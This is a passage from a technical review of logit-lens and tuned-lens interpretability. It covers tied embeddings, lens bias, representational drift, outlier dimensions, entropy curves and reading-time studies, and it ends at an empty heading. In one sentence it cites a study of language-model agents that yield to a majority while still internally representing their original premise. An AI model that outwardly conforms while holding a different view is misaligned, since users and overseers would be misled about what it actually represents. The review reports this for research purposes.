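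To test whether this imbalance shapes the matrix, they trained the tied model again with the input side's gradients multiplied by five. After 10,000 steps, similarity to the untied input matrix had risen from 0.216 to 0.222, and similarity to the untied output matrix had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the predicted direction but small, and each comes from a single training run.

The rise on the input side is especially hard to interpret because even unrelated matrices show some similarity after fitting. For two random matrices with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, the best rotation gives an average cosine of roughly $0.85\sqrt{d/n}$, which is 0.17 for OLMo-1B's 2,048 coordinates and about 50,000 tokens. In a shorter version of the experiment, measured after 1,000 steps, the similarity to the untied input matrix was 0.172 without scaling and 0.173 with the input gradients multiplied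 by ten. Both match the value expected by chance, presumably because the untied input matrix was still close to its random starting values.

There is good evidence that a tied matrix ends up resembling an output matrix, reasonable evidence that stronger output gradients contribute to this, and much weaker evidence that the early layers suffer. Because of this resemblance, the runners-up in a tied model's earliest logit lens readings are probably tokens that the model scores similarly as outputs, and they needn't be candidates for the next word.

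### Size comparisons that are really tying comparisons

Developers have a practical reason to tie the embeddings in small models, where the vocabulary matrices make up a large share of the parameters. In Pythia 70M, which is untied, the two matrices account for 73% of the parameters, and tying them would shrink the model from 70.4 million parameters to 44.7 million. In Pythia 2.8B, they account for only 9%.

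The Qwen3 family ties the embeddings in its 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models but not in those with 8B parameters or more. A plot of lens readings across the family could therefore show the input token dominating the early layers up to 4B and disappearing at 8B. The change in tying could produce this pattern by itself, so the plot wouldn't establish that larger models shift from the input token to a prediction in earlier layers.

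Comparing model sizes requires a range in which tying doesn't change. Within Qwen3, the three tied models can be compared with one another, and the larger models separately. Pythia is untied at every size from 70M to 12B, so it allows a much wider comparison. If a trend appears both in Pythia and among the tied Qwen3 models, tying is unlikely to be the cause. Size and tying also change together in Lopardo and colleagues' Qwen3 pair, where the untied model is twice as large.

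### Checking for input-token readings

The most useful check is to plot the input token's rank at every layer, next to the rank of the model's final top token. The input token is the one at the position being read, such as "is" at the end of "The capital of France is". If it starts at rank 1 and stays there for half the layers, the top-1 tokens in those layers give little information about the next word. The final top token may still be rising through the ranks in those layers, but a grid of top-1 tokens would not show this.

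One can also remove the input token from the list and look at the next few candidates. It makes sense to remove its close variants too, such as the plural or the capitalised form, because their vectors are similar. *Copy Suppression* found an average cosine similarity of 0.520 between related tokens in one set of examples in GPT-2 small. If the input token has a probability of 0.90 and "Paris" has 0.04, removing the input token and rescaling the rest raises "Paris" to 0.40, although the hidden state hasn't changed, so it's better to report the rank and the original probability. The input token should stay in the list where repetition is a plausible continuation, as in "very very", and in the last-layer test, which needs every logit.

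To find out where an input-token reading comes from, one can subtract the embedding from the hidden state and decode the remainder, keeping the original scale. If the token drops out of the top ranks, the reading came from the original embedding. If it stays, the layers have written the token again, though not necessarily as a prediction. For Gemma, the vector to subtract is the embedding multiplied by $\sqrt{d}$.

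Finally, the prompt shouldn't contain the answer. Excluding the token at the current position doesn't help if attention has copied the answer from earlier in the text, as it could in the "plasma" passage or in a multiple-choice question that lists the options. The Dallas question avoids this problem because it contains neither "Texas" nor "Austin". Rana's prompts have to name the forbidden word, so a high rank for that word in a middle layer could reflect either the model's tendency to answer with it or a copy of the word from the instruction. Running the same question without the instruction would show how highly the word ranks when there is nothing to copy.

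## Measuring lens bias and drift between layers

A lens can follow the model's readout path exactly and still misread layer 10, because layer 10 may encode information differently from the last layer. If the resulting errors tend to point in the same direction, averaging over a lot of text reveals them. Belrose and colleagues introduced this measurement in 2023 and diagnosed the causes of the errors, a diagnosis that later papers still cite.

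### Lens bias in a three-token vocabulary

Lens bias at layer $\ell$ is the KL divergence between the model's average output and the lens's average reading:

$$\text{bias}_\ell = D(\bar p \,\|\, \bar q_\ell)$$

Here $\bar p(v)$ is the probability (not the logit) that the model's final output gives to token $v$, averaged over every position in a large sample of text, and $\bar q_\ell(v)$ is the same average for the lens at layer $\ell$.

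Suppose a vocabulary contains only "the", "city" and "zinc", and the text has two equally common contexts. The table lists the three words' probabilities in that order.

| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Lens X | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 |
| Lens Y | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |

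Lens X gives "the" half the probability it should have and "zinc" too much. Its bias is

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.25} + 0.25\log_2\frac{0.25}{0.25} + 0.25\log_2\frac{0.25}{0.5} = 0.25 \text{ bits}$$

Lens Y has zero bias because its errors in the two contexts cancel, but it predicts the model's output less accurately than lens X. If we compute the KL divergence in each context and then average, we get 1.2 bits for Y and 0.32 for X. A lens with low bias can therefore still be inaccurate. High bias does show that a lens is inaccurate, because the divergence between two averages can never exceed the average of the divergences at individual positions.

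### How large the bias can be

Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens had a bias of around 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B. This means that the lens underestimates the average probability of the tokens the model favours by a typical factor of about 16 to 32. For comparison, they measured a bias of 0.0068 bits, or a factor of about 1.005, between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B.

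The Pythia figure is so small because even a weak model learns how common each token is. A lens can match the model's average output without using the context, but the logit lens fails to. A lens that gave every token the same probability would score about 5 bits, the gap between the maximum entropy of 15.6 bits and the entropy of GPT-Neo's average output, which is probably around 10 or 11 bits for ordinary English text. By this measure, the logit lens does little better at most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B.

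GPT-Neo is one of the lens's worst cases, so the figure shouldn't be carried over to other models.

### Why a biased curve is not a changing belief

Belrose and colleagues argue that bias rules out the common description of a sequence of readings as a belief that changes with the evidence, in which the model first expects "million" and then changes its mind. A rational forecaster can't expect her own forecast to move in a known direction, because if she expected tomorrow's probability to be higher, she should already have raised today's.

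Lens X breaks this rule. It gives "the" an average probability of 0.25, while the model's final output gives it an average of 0.5, so anyone can predict the rise before seeing the text. Someone who treated X's readings as fair odds would charge an average of 0.25 for a bet that pays 1 if the next token is "the". If the model's final probabilities match how often tokens occur, the buyer gains an average of 0.25 per bet.

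A lens can pass this test even if its curve doesn't record the model's beliefs. Lens Y is unbiased, but whenever it gives "the" a probability of 0.8, the model's final probability is 0.2, and a gambler could exploit that just as easily. Failing the test doesn't show that the lens is at fault either, because training never required the hidden state at layer 10 to contain a calibrated forecast.

The argument does not affect comparisons in which the bias cancels. Suppose that, at some layer, the lens adds a constant $c_t$ to the logit of token $t$. The gap between the logits of "Austin" and "Sacramento" on one prompt then includes $c_{\text{Austin}} - c_{\text{Sacramento}}$. This term cancels when we subtract the gap on a prompt about a Californian city from the gap on a prompt about Dallas, as long as the norm's scale is similar in both.

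*Silent Dissent* (2026) uses a different subtraction to study whether language-model agents that give in to a majority still represent their original premise. For Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, it measures how often an entity from the premise appears among a lens's top 100 tokens and subtracts the rate for a control entity. This removes any lens bias that affects both entities equally, but not a bias towards the premise entity's own words, so the control entity's words should be about as common.

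Chlenski and colleagues repeated their comparison of models with a tuned lens instead of the logit lens and found no significant change in the results. This exploratory check used 100 held-out prompts and one random seed. Their method measures how a model's response changes when they delete a sentence from the prompt, so any constant bias in the lens would largely cancel, which may be why the choice of lens made so little difference.

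### The constant that later layers add

Belrose and colleagues propose two causes. The first is that the lens discards the constant correction that later layers add on average. Adding a constant vector to the hidden state before the final norm can make up for this.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, found what looks like such a constant in the last layer of several newer models. They searched for outlier dimensions, meaning coordinates whose median value over 50,000 text samples ranks among the largest 1% of all the layer's values. Pythia 12B has 36 of them among its 5,120 coordinates, and most are not outliers in earlier layers. Setting these 36 to zero reduced the model's accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3%, while zeroing 36 random coordinates changed it by at most 0.1%.

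When Macocco and colleagues kept only the 36 outliers and set everything else to zero, the model predicted just 195 different tokens, and "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 samples. The outliers raise the logit of "the" even where it is the wrong token. They add around 5 to it in contexts where Pythia 12B predicts "States", correctly or not, and the other coordinates have to outweigh this for the model to predict "States". Adding 5 to a token's logit multiplies its odds relative to any other token by about 150.

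A reading from a middle layer lacks any part of this constant that later layers add, but it keeps the part from the final norm, because the lens applies that norm's gain and bias at every layer. In Pythia 12B, the last MLP and the norm's parameters both seem to contribute, whereas in Llama 3 8B the constant appears to come from the last MLP alone. In GPT-2 small, the final norm's bias favours common tokens at every layer, which may be one reason the lens works better on that model.

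The missing constant should make early readings favour rare tokens, and Gupta, Yeung and colleagues found this in Pythia 6.9B in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025). They averaged each token's probability over many Wikipedia passages. In early layers, the logit lens gave frequent tokens far too little probability, and the gap narrowed with depth. Its early top-1 tokens came mostly from outside the thousand most frequent. The tuned lens instead favoured frequent tokens early on. The ten most frequent made up more than 75% of its top-1 tokens at the first layer, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions.

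Lens bias has to be measured from average probabilities rather than top-1 tokens, so the 75% figure doesn't mean that the tuned lens is biased towards common tokens. Without any information about the context, the best prediction gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. That prediction has no lens bias, but its top-1 token is always the most common one. Gupta and colleagues plotted average probabilities but didn't calculate the bias in bits, so their results can't be compared directly with the GPT-Neo figure.

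Macocco and colleagues found this constant in only five of eight models, including Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 13B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In Gemma 2 9B, however, zeroing the six outliers barely changed accuracy (from 48.4% to 48.0%), and their contributions to the logits summed to almost zero. So the outliers are unlikely to explain the poor readings that *JLence* got from the middle of that model.

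A constant added by late layers can also look like a decision made there. *Benford's Curse* (2025) used the logit lens to study why language models prefer small digits when they make up numbers. The digit 1 had little advantage in the middle layers but a strong one in the last few, and the paper concludes that the preference arises mainly in those last layers. They may write the preference, but it could also exist earlier in a form the output matrix doesn't decode. The lens readings alone can't show which explanation is right.

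### Drift and outlier dimensions

Adding a constant can't repair a reading if the layers use different directions for the same information. This representational drift is the second proposed cause. To measure it, Belrose and colleagues computed the covariance matrix of each layer's hidden states, which records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together. They compared two layers' matrices $A$ and $B$ with a cosine similarity:

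$$\frac{\sum_{ij} A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} A_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} B_{ij}^2}}$$

This similarity equals 1 if one matrix is a positive multiple of the other, so changing the overall length of the hidden states does not affect it. Layers further apart tended to be less similar, and the last layer often differed sharply from those before it.

Covariance is only indirect evidence about decoding. Reversing the sign of every coordinate would leave the covariance unchanged but reverse the lens's ranking, apart from any bias term. Changes in directions that the output matrix ignores would alter the covariance without harming the lens's prediction. Applying a map trained to decode one layer of Pythia 12B to another layer gives better evidence. The loss rose only modestly for nearby layers, and rose more where covariance similarity was lower (rank correlation of −0.78).

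In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two outlier dimensions, out of 5,120, that dominate the covariance. As an invented example, suppose these two have a typical size of 100 and the other 5,118 a typical size of 1, with all of them uncorrelated and averaging zero. The variances are then 10,000 and 1. The similarity formula multiplies each dimension's variance in one layer by its variance in the other, so when two layers share the outliers, those two dimensions contribute 200 million to the sum and all the others only about 5,000. The layers will look almost identical regardless of the other dimensions. A layer without the outliers will have a similarity of only about 0.02 to a layer with them. Belrose and colleagues had to remove the two outliers before the smooth drift with depth became visible.

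The same two coordinates would also distort the norm. In the example, they raise the root mean square from 1 to about 2.2, so the norm shrinks every other coordinate by that factor. If the other coordinates gave one token a lead of 4 logits over another, that lead falls to 1.8, and the odds fall from 55:1 to about 6:1. The two outliers are each about 45 in size after the division. If the output matrix's weights for two tokens differ by 0.1 on one of these coordinates, the gap between their logits moves by 4.5. Training fitted those weights to the values that coordinate takes in the last layer, which may be quite different.

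These two outliers are probably not the same phenomenon as the 36 in Pythia 12B's last layer, most of which only become outliers near the end. The two may be closer to "massive activations", which Macocco and colleagues describe as a few coordinates that reach about 1,000 times the mean, mostly in the middle layers and only at certain tokens, such as punctuation marks. If so, the norm would flatten the lens's readings much more in some columns of its grid than in others.

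Replacing an outlier with its average value and applying the lens again can test whether the outlier causes a strange reading. Replacing it with zero is riskier because, as Belrose and colleagues point out, a readout may rely on a coordinate as a constant even if its value carries no information about the text. Zeroing it would then damage the reading and make the coordinate look more informative than it is.

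A similar test can help separate the two proposed causes. One computes the average difference between the last hidden state and the state at layer $\ell$ on one set of texts, then adds that vector to the layer-$\ell$ state before the norm when reading other texts. If the readings improve a lot, the missing constant was a large part of the problem. If they stay poor, drift or information the model has not yet computed could explain why.

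### GPT-Neo, BLOOM and the last layer

In 2021, nostalgebraist found that the plain lens extracted nothing useful from the GPT-Neo models. He tried keeping the last layer as part of the readout:

$$\text{LogitLens}^{\text{ext}}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}\big(h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell)\big)\,W_U$$

This only partly fixed the problem. Belrose and colleagues still got no interpretable predictions from the extended lens before layer 21 of the 32 in GPT-Neo 2.7B, although the tuned lens succeeded in earlier layers on the same text. That result comes from a single excerpt, but the bias of 4 to 5 bits was measured on a large sample, also with the last layer included in the lens. Either most of the missing constant comes from other layers, or the last layer doesn't supply it when it receives a hidden state unlike those it was trained on.

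The 2023 tuned lens paper measured perplexity on BLOOM 560M with and without the last layer in the readout, and the tuned lens did substantially better than the logit lens in both cases. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* cites this work as showing that the logit lens fails entirely on BLOOM and OPT, but the only OPT model named in the 2023 paper's text is the smallest, with 125 million parameters. Newer models can also be hard to read, as *JLence* found when looking for "Paris" in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B.

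The plain lens shows what the output matrix can decode from a hidden state. The extended lens keeps the last layer, so it shows what the matrix can decode after that layer has processed the state. The last layer has its own attention and MLP, so it can copy a word from an earlier position or retrieve one that the output matrix couldn't have decoded at layer $\ell$. If the extended lens produces "Paris", the hidden state contributed to that result but may not have contained "Paris" in a form the output matrix could decode.

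The extended lens also matches the model's output one layer early. After layer 31 of GPT-Neo 2.7B, it runs the only remaining layer, as the model does, so its reading must equal the final output. A claim that the answer is already present after layer 31 would therefore be true by construction. For the same reason, the extended lens can't show what the last layer changes, such as the rise in entropy that Stolfo and colleagues traced to neurons in that layer.

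A plot should carry a warning if it combines curves from lenses that keep the model's last layer with curves from lenses that leave it out. Belrose and colleagues kept the last layer for GPT-Neo but left it out for GPT-2, OPT and Pythia, so differences between their GPT-Neo curves and the others may partly reflect the change in readout.

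## Judging early-layer readings in small and shallow models

A plot of KL divergence against depth reaches zero at the last layer, but it may also have a low point near the input. Plots of entropy, rank and surprisal can show a similar early minimum. Such a curve could mean that a good guess forms early, disappears in the middle layers and returns at the end, but several more mundane explanations also fit, and a small model has few layers with which to rule them out.

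### How a curve can dip without a prediction

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, and the model's final output gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Reading | Probabilities of A, B and C | KL divergence (bits) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.29 | 1.58 |
| Middle layer | 0.05, 0.9, 0.05 | 1.78 | 0.57 |
| Late layer | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.03 | 1.36 |
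| Final output | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0 | 1.30 |

The first layer's reading contains no information about the text, yet its KL divergence is a sixth of the middle layer's. The middle layer puts 90% of the probability on the wrong token, which gives a much higher divergence than an even spread does. The first layer's low value shows only that its reading is diffuse.

The gap can be much larger in a real vocabulary. In GPT-2, a uniform reading has a divergence of 11.6 bits if the final output has an entropy of 4 bits. The divergence of a confidently wrong reading has no upper limit. If the final output gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and an early reading gives it $2^{-40}$, the divergence is at least 19 bits, regardless of the other tokens' probabilities.

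A true dip in the curve also needs a high point before the low one. The embedding layer of a tied model can produce this high point, because the lens often gives the input token nearly all the probability there. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, read ten models at every layer and found that the embedding readings of GPT-2 and OPT, both tied, give the next word a surprisal ($-\log p$) of tens of nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). A uniform guess over GPT-2's vocabulary would give it 10.8 nats. A first layer that cancelled the input token and put nothing in its place would therefore lower the curve steeply. Some of the jump that nostalgebraist saw after GPT-2's first layer may have arisen this way.

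Two horizontal lines on the plot make such dips easier to recognise. One is the divergence of a uniform guess, and the other is the divergence of a reading that gives every token its average probability $\bar p$, regardless of the text. Averaged over many positions, these are

$$\log_2 V - \overline{H(p)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad H(\bar p) - \overline{H(p)}$$

where $\overline{H(p)}$ is the average entropy of the final output. For English text, the word-frequency line probably lies about 5 bits below the uniform one in GPT-2. A first layer could therefore beat a uniform guess by 5 bits without using the text at all. In GPT-2 small, the final LayerNorm's bias pushes readings that way. Only a dip below the word-frequency line is evidence that the reading depends on the text.

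### When low entropy means a confident mistake

In the three-token example, the lens assigns high probability to the wrong token at the middle layer. Entropy is lowest at that layer, but KL divergence from the final output is highest. Someone who plotted only entropy would miss the mismatch and conclude that the model's prediction was settled there.

Entropy near the input can be low even in an untrained network. GPT-2's weights conventionally start as random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.02. In a tied network as wide as GPT-2 XL, with 1,600 coordinates, the input token's logit at the embedding layer is then about 0.02 × 1,600 = 32, ignoring the position vectors. The other tokens' logits scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.8, so softmax gives the input token practically all the probability and the entropy is close to zero. Position vectors of the same size as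 the embeddings would lower the input token's logit to about 23, which is still high enough to keep the entropy close to zero.

For GPT-2 small, which has 768 coordinates, the same calculation gives about 15 without position vectors and 11 with them. At 11, the input token gets only about half the probability, because the other 50,256 tokens have about the same total weight in the softmax. So two untrained tied models can differ in their earliest entropy because one is wider.

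*Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2026) compared entropy curves across 12 models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 100 million to 9 billion parameters. Each curve shows the entropy of the logit lens reading at each layer, averaged over 32 tokens generated from a blank prompt. In the GPT models, entropy began high and fell gradually. The Llama models had an early entropy minimum. Their entropy began low, rose to a long plateau and fell again at the end.

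Ali and colleagues interpret a rise in entropy as the model adding candidates for the next token, and a fall as the model removing them. They support this by showing that entropy rises and falls with the number of tokens needed to cover 60% of the probability (rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.88 in four models). This shows that entropy tracks how many tokens share the probability, but not that those tokens are candidates for the next word. If the first Llama readings put nearly all the probability on the input token, the rise that follows comes from that token losing probability. A list of the top tokens at those layers would show whether this happens.

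Tying may be part of the explanation, since the small Llama 3.2 models are tied and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 is not. *Entropy-Lens* says in its main text that curves for the whole Llama family start low, but an appendix compares curves that start high to those of "GPTs or larger LLaMa models". If the larger Llamas do start high, only the tied Llamas have the early minimum. Tying can't be enough on its own, though, because GPT-2 is also tied and its curve starts high. Ali and colleagues say they don't know which parts of the architecture or training shape the curves.

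They also skipped the layer with the largest rise in entropy, which reduced every Llama model they tested to chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They conclude that the expansion phase is critical. But when entropy starts low and then rises to a plateau, the largest rise is probably near the input, and Belrose and colleagues found that only the first layer of Pythia was indispensable. As a control, they skipped random layers. Other early layers would have been a better comparison, because the damage may come from the layer's position rather than from anything entropy measures.

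The last point is also worth checking in any reproduction of these curves. The paper's short example code normalises GPT-2's last state twice, because Hugging Face returns that state already normalised. The published plots may be unaffected, since the main experiments used TransformerLens.

### One layer in twelve

One layer is 16.7% of the depth of a six-layer model such as Pythia 70M, 8.3% of a 12-layer model such as GPT-2 small and 2.1% of a 48-layer model such as GPT-2 XL. "The first fifth of the model" therefore means one layer in Pythia 70M, two in GPT-2 small and nine in GPT-2 XL. A dip that spans 8% of the depth covers four readings in the 48-layer model, which can be checked against one another, but only one in the 12-layer model.

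The same arithmetic can make small and large models look different when they behave the same way. If the first layer of every model cancels the input token, that layer takes up 8.3% of the curve in the small model and 2.1% in the large one. On a relative axis, the cancellation looks like a distinct early phase in the small model but only a brief change in the large one.

Ali and colleagues found that curves from one family line up on a relative axis, and suggest that models with fewer than 4 billion parameters carry out a coarser version of the same process. The alignment is only approximate, since a simple classifier could still identify a model's size class after they stretched all the curves to the same length. Its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 96% for size class, almost as high as the 98% for family. If curves from the same model appeared in both the training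 and the test half, the classifier may have recognised individual models, and both scores would be weak evidence about families or sizes.

Choosing a layer after seeing the curve adds another bias. Suppose the true curve is flat and each layer's value has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the lowest of 12 values will be about 1.6 below the true level, and the lowest of 48 about 2.2 below. Deeper models have more layers where a chance dip can occur, although noise in neighbouring layers is usually correlated, which reduces the effect. But each noisy value makes up more of a shallow model's curve, and if noise moves the minimum by one layer in a 12-layer model, its apparent depth changes by 8.3 percentage points.

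Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, gives figures for a 12-layer model, GPT-2 small, on 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text. They show how often the top-1 token was the actual next token:

| Reading taken after | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Layer 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Layer 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Layer 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| Layer 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| Layer 11 (last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

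Accuracy never falls from one layer to the next under either lens, so not every 12-layer model has an early peak followed by a decline. KL divergence could still dip on the same text, because accuracy depends only on the top token.

At layer 0, the tuned lens is right three times as often as the logit lens, but the gap in percentage points is widest at layer 6, in the middle of the model. The 3.0% accuracy is very low in absolute terms. "The" probably makes up around one token in twenty of such text, so always guessing "the" might do as well as the logit lens does at layer 3.

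Some early predictions are real. In one of Balogh's examples, "Lincoln" is already the top token after "Abraham" at layer 0. In a prompt about the speed of light, "second" reaches the top only at the last layer. The previous word is enough to predict "Lincoln", so a useful third baseline is a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it.

In Balogh's data, the tuned lens ranks the right token first at one or more layers for 47% of tokens, but the final accuracy is 39%. For the 8% in between, a lens reading was right at some layer and the model's output was wrong. These could be cases of lost knowledge, but searching thirteen readings per token also gives thirteen chances to be right by luck. Balogh calls the layer where the right token first reaches the top its "first lock-in", although in these cases the token doesn't stay at the top.

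### Reading times as a test case

Psycholinguists have tested readings from different layers against the time people take to read each word. People read unexpected words more slowly, and surprisal from a language model predicts some of the delay. Researchers usually fit a regression that predicts reading times from word length, word frequency and similar factors, then add surprisal and measure how much the log-likelihood improves. Surprisal from larger models often fits reading times worse, which had led researchers to consider those models less human-like.

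Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, suggested that the problem came from using only the last layer. They applied the logit lens to 21 GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models with 6 to 64 layers, and the tuned lens to 14 of them. Earlier layers usually fitted better than the last for gaze durations and for self-paced reading, in which people press a button to see each word. Later layers usually fitted better for slower measures, including the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears.

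One of their N400 datasets has a striking early optimum, which depends on how they took the reading. These are the improvements in fit, multiplied by 1,000, for data from University College London:

| Reading | First fifth of layers | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, all words | 57.5 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 12.9 | 32.3 |
| Tuned lens, all words | 11.3 | 6.1 | 16.2 | 29.5 | 37.1 |
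| Logit lens, last words of clauses | 3.8 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 8.1 | 16.3 |

The earliest layers fit best by a wide margin with the logit lens, but the latest layers fit best with the tuned lens. The early optimum also disappears under the logit lens when the analysis covers only the last words of clauses and sentences. The two lenses were applied to different sets of models, which could contribute to the difference between lenses but not to the change within the logit lens results. The lenses agree better on most of the other datasets. For self-paced reading of the Natural Stories texts, the improvement in fit falls from the first fifth of the layers to the last under both lenses, from 23.6 to 7.1 with the logit lens and from 16.9 to 6.3 with the tuned lens.

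Kuribayashi and colleagues also found that the best layer's fit improves with model size, although the last layer's fit often doesn't. Larger models usually have more layers, so some of this trend could come from picking the best of more layers. To check this, they counted how many internal layers beat the best last-layer result in the same family. The share was typically about 80% in models with at least a billion parameters, which is too high to be explained by a few layers fitting well by chance. It was much lower in some cases, including zero for Pythia 1B on one set of gaze durations.

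A good fit to gaze durations in an early layer isn't evidence that the layer holds an early version of the final prediction. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that the correlation between each layer's surprisal and a bigram model's was strongest in early layers and declined steadily with depth. Early readings may fit gaze durations because both depend heavily on the word and its immediate neighbour.

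In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) revisit a 2025 result on model size. By their account, Kuribayashi and colleagues found that logit lens surprisal fits best at earlier layers in larger models and at later layers in smaller ones. Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues also find that it fits best at late layers in two fairly small models, GPT-2 small and the multilingual mGPT. The "opposite trends" they report don't contradict the 2025 result, because they concern a different predictor. When they predicted reading times from the whole hidden state, early layers did best, often layer 2 of mGPT's 24.

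That early minimum in prediction error has little to do with predicting the next word. Surprisal is computed at the position before a word, but Tsipidi and colleagues take the hidden state at the word itself, after the model has received it. An early hidden state can carry information about the word's form and frequency, both of which affect how long people look at it. When the researchers shuffled the reading times used to fit the regressions, the errors rose but some of the pattern across layers remained, so part of the curve's shape doesn't depend on how people read those words.

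Their logit lens results also fail the last-layer test. On English gaze durations, the lens at mGPT's last layer (24) reduced the squared error by 97, while the model's own surprisal reduced it by 51, though both figures vary widely between test folds. The two reductions should be identical. The paper's text includes the final norm in the lens, but its formula and a footnote exclude it. The paper's late optimum may therefore come partly from how the code normalises intermediate states.

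Riccio and Maturo asked whether it matters *where* in the network a word's surprisal changes. If $s_i$ is the surprisal after layer $i$ of $L$, with $s_0$ read from the embedding, their "resolution depth" is the average position of the changes, weighted by size:

$$D = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{L} \frac{i - 1/2}{L}\,|s_i - s_{i-1}|}{\sum_{i=1}^{L} |s_i - s_{i-1}|}$$

Suppose a four-layer model has a surprisal of 10 at the embedding and 4, 3, 3 and 2 after its four layers. Most of the change comes in the first layer, and $D$ is 0.25. If the embedding reading were 40, as it could be in a tied model, $D$ would be 0.15. If the embedding reading were left out, $D$ would be 0.63. The embedding reading alone can therefore determine whether a word counts as resolved early or late.

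They tested $D$ on 81,957 words from eight English reading datasets. People took longer to read words that the models resolved later, and the words after them, than equally surprising words resolved earlier. The table shows how much $D$ improved predictions on texts left out of the fitting, in thousandths of a nat per word. The regressions already included other summaries of the layers, such as the surprisal at the best single layer. These summaries also have to be computed with one lens or the other.

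| Lens for $D$ | Lens for the other layer summaries | With the embedding reading | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Tuned | 0.26 (p = 0.001) | 0.19 (p = 0.006) |
| Logit | Tuned | 0.44 (p < 0.001) | 0.16 (p = 0.010) |
| Logit | Logit | 0.22 (p = 0.025) | 0.01 (p = 0.39) |

The logit lens gives both the largest gain, 0.44, and the smallest. Riccio and Maturo attribute much of the 0.44 to the first step in GPT-2 and OPT, where the tied embeddings produce very large surprisals. Almost none of the gain remains when the embedding reading is removed and every layer summary comes from the logit lens.

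The tuned lens result holds after the same removal. That could mean the hidden states contain information about timing that the logit lens is too crude to recover. The trained maps could also contribute to the result. Riccio and Maturo used the released maps, and they note that a later version of the tuned lens paper describes these as severely undertrained. Timing may not be the main source of the gain. The average surprisal over all layers, which doesn't depend on their order, gives a gain of 0.14 by itself, and $D$ adds only 0.10 to it (p = 0.067).

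### Separating depth from everything else

None of these studies separates the effect of depth on early readings from the effects of embedding tying, normalisation and training data. *Darkness Visible* covers only one model. The model families in *Entropy-Lens* differ in all of these respects, and the reading-time studies mostly compare GPT-2 and OPT, which have tied embeddings, with Pythia, which has untied embeddings and different training data.

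Pythia again offers the best ready-made comparison, because its models were also trained on the same kind of data. Pythia 1B and 1.4B both have 2,048 coordinates, but 1B has 16 layers and 1.4B has 24, so they differ mainly in depth. Pythia 410M and 1.4B both have 24 layers, so they differ mainly in width. If an early dip changes between 1B and 1.4B but stays the same between 410M and 1.4B, that would be reasonable evidence that depth affects it. Training several models that differ only in their number of layers would give stronger evidence.

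**Untrained networks** show how much of a curve comes from the architecture and vocabulary. Riccio and Maturo ran their logit lens analysis on four of them and found no gain (−0.03, against 0.22 for trained models). This rules out architecture and tokenisation as the source of the 0.22, but not the embeddings, because training changes those too. They also cite earlier work in which the top-ranked tokens settled in order through the layers even in untrained networks, so an orderly progression isn't proof of learned computation. Tsipidi and colleagues had no such baseline because running one would have taken too much compute.

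Error bars should come from resampling whole texts, since words from one text aren't independent. The Natural Stories data that Riccio and Maturo analysed include 9,237 words but only ten stories. For a lens curve, one can draw texts with replacement, recompute the curve and find its minimum, then repeat this several hundred times. If the minimum moves between layer 1 and layer 7 from one draw to the next, its location is unreliable, even if the average curve looks smooth.

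A chosen layer should also be tested on texts that weren't used to choose it. Hayakawa and Saggion (2026), in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, studied people reading English as a second language. They picked the best layer using 11 texts and tested it on the twelfth, repeating this for each text. The chosen layer generally still beat the last layer, but the improvements were small. Some of their curves, including those of Gemma 3 4B and OLMo 2 13B, had several peaks, so a little noise could make a distant layer look best.

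To avoid relying on one peak, they also calculated the average layer depth, weighting each layer by its improvement in fit. For first-pass gaze durations, this average was deeper for readers with smaller vocabularies in 10 of 12 models. The mean difference was 0.024 of the model's depth, which is less than one layer in any model with 40 layers or fewer. A weighted average can detect a shift that small, but it doesn't show that the two groups match different layers.

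It also helps to plot each curve against both layer number and relative depth. If a dip comes from the first layer's treatment of the embedding, it should stay at layer 1 in models with 12, 24 and 48 layers, which is 8.3%, 4.2% and 2.1% of the depth. If it comes from a stage of processing that scales with the model's depth, it should stay at the same relative depth, say a quarter, which is layer 3, 6 and 12. In a 12-layer model, the two predicted positions can be only two layers apart, so that model alone may not show which explanation is right.

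## Deciding whether to use a trained lens

The logit lens applies the model's final norm and unembedding matrix to every layer's hidden state. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens do the same, but first multiply the state by a matrix made for its layer, which can correct for representational drift. Gradient descent produces the tuned lens's matrix, while the Jacobian lens's matrix is an average of measurements on the model. The two lenses can produce different words from the same hidden state.

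### How the tuned lens learns its maps

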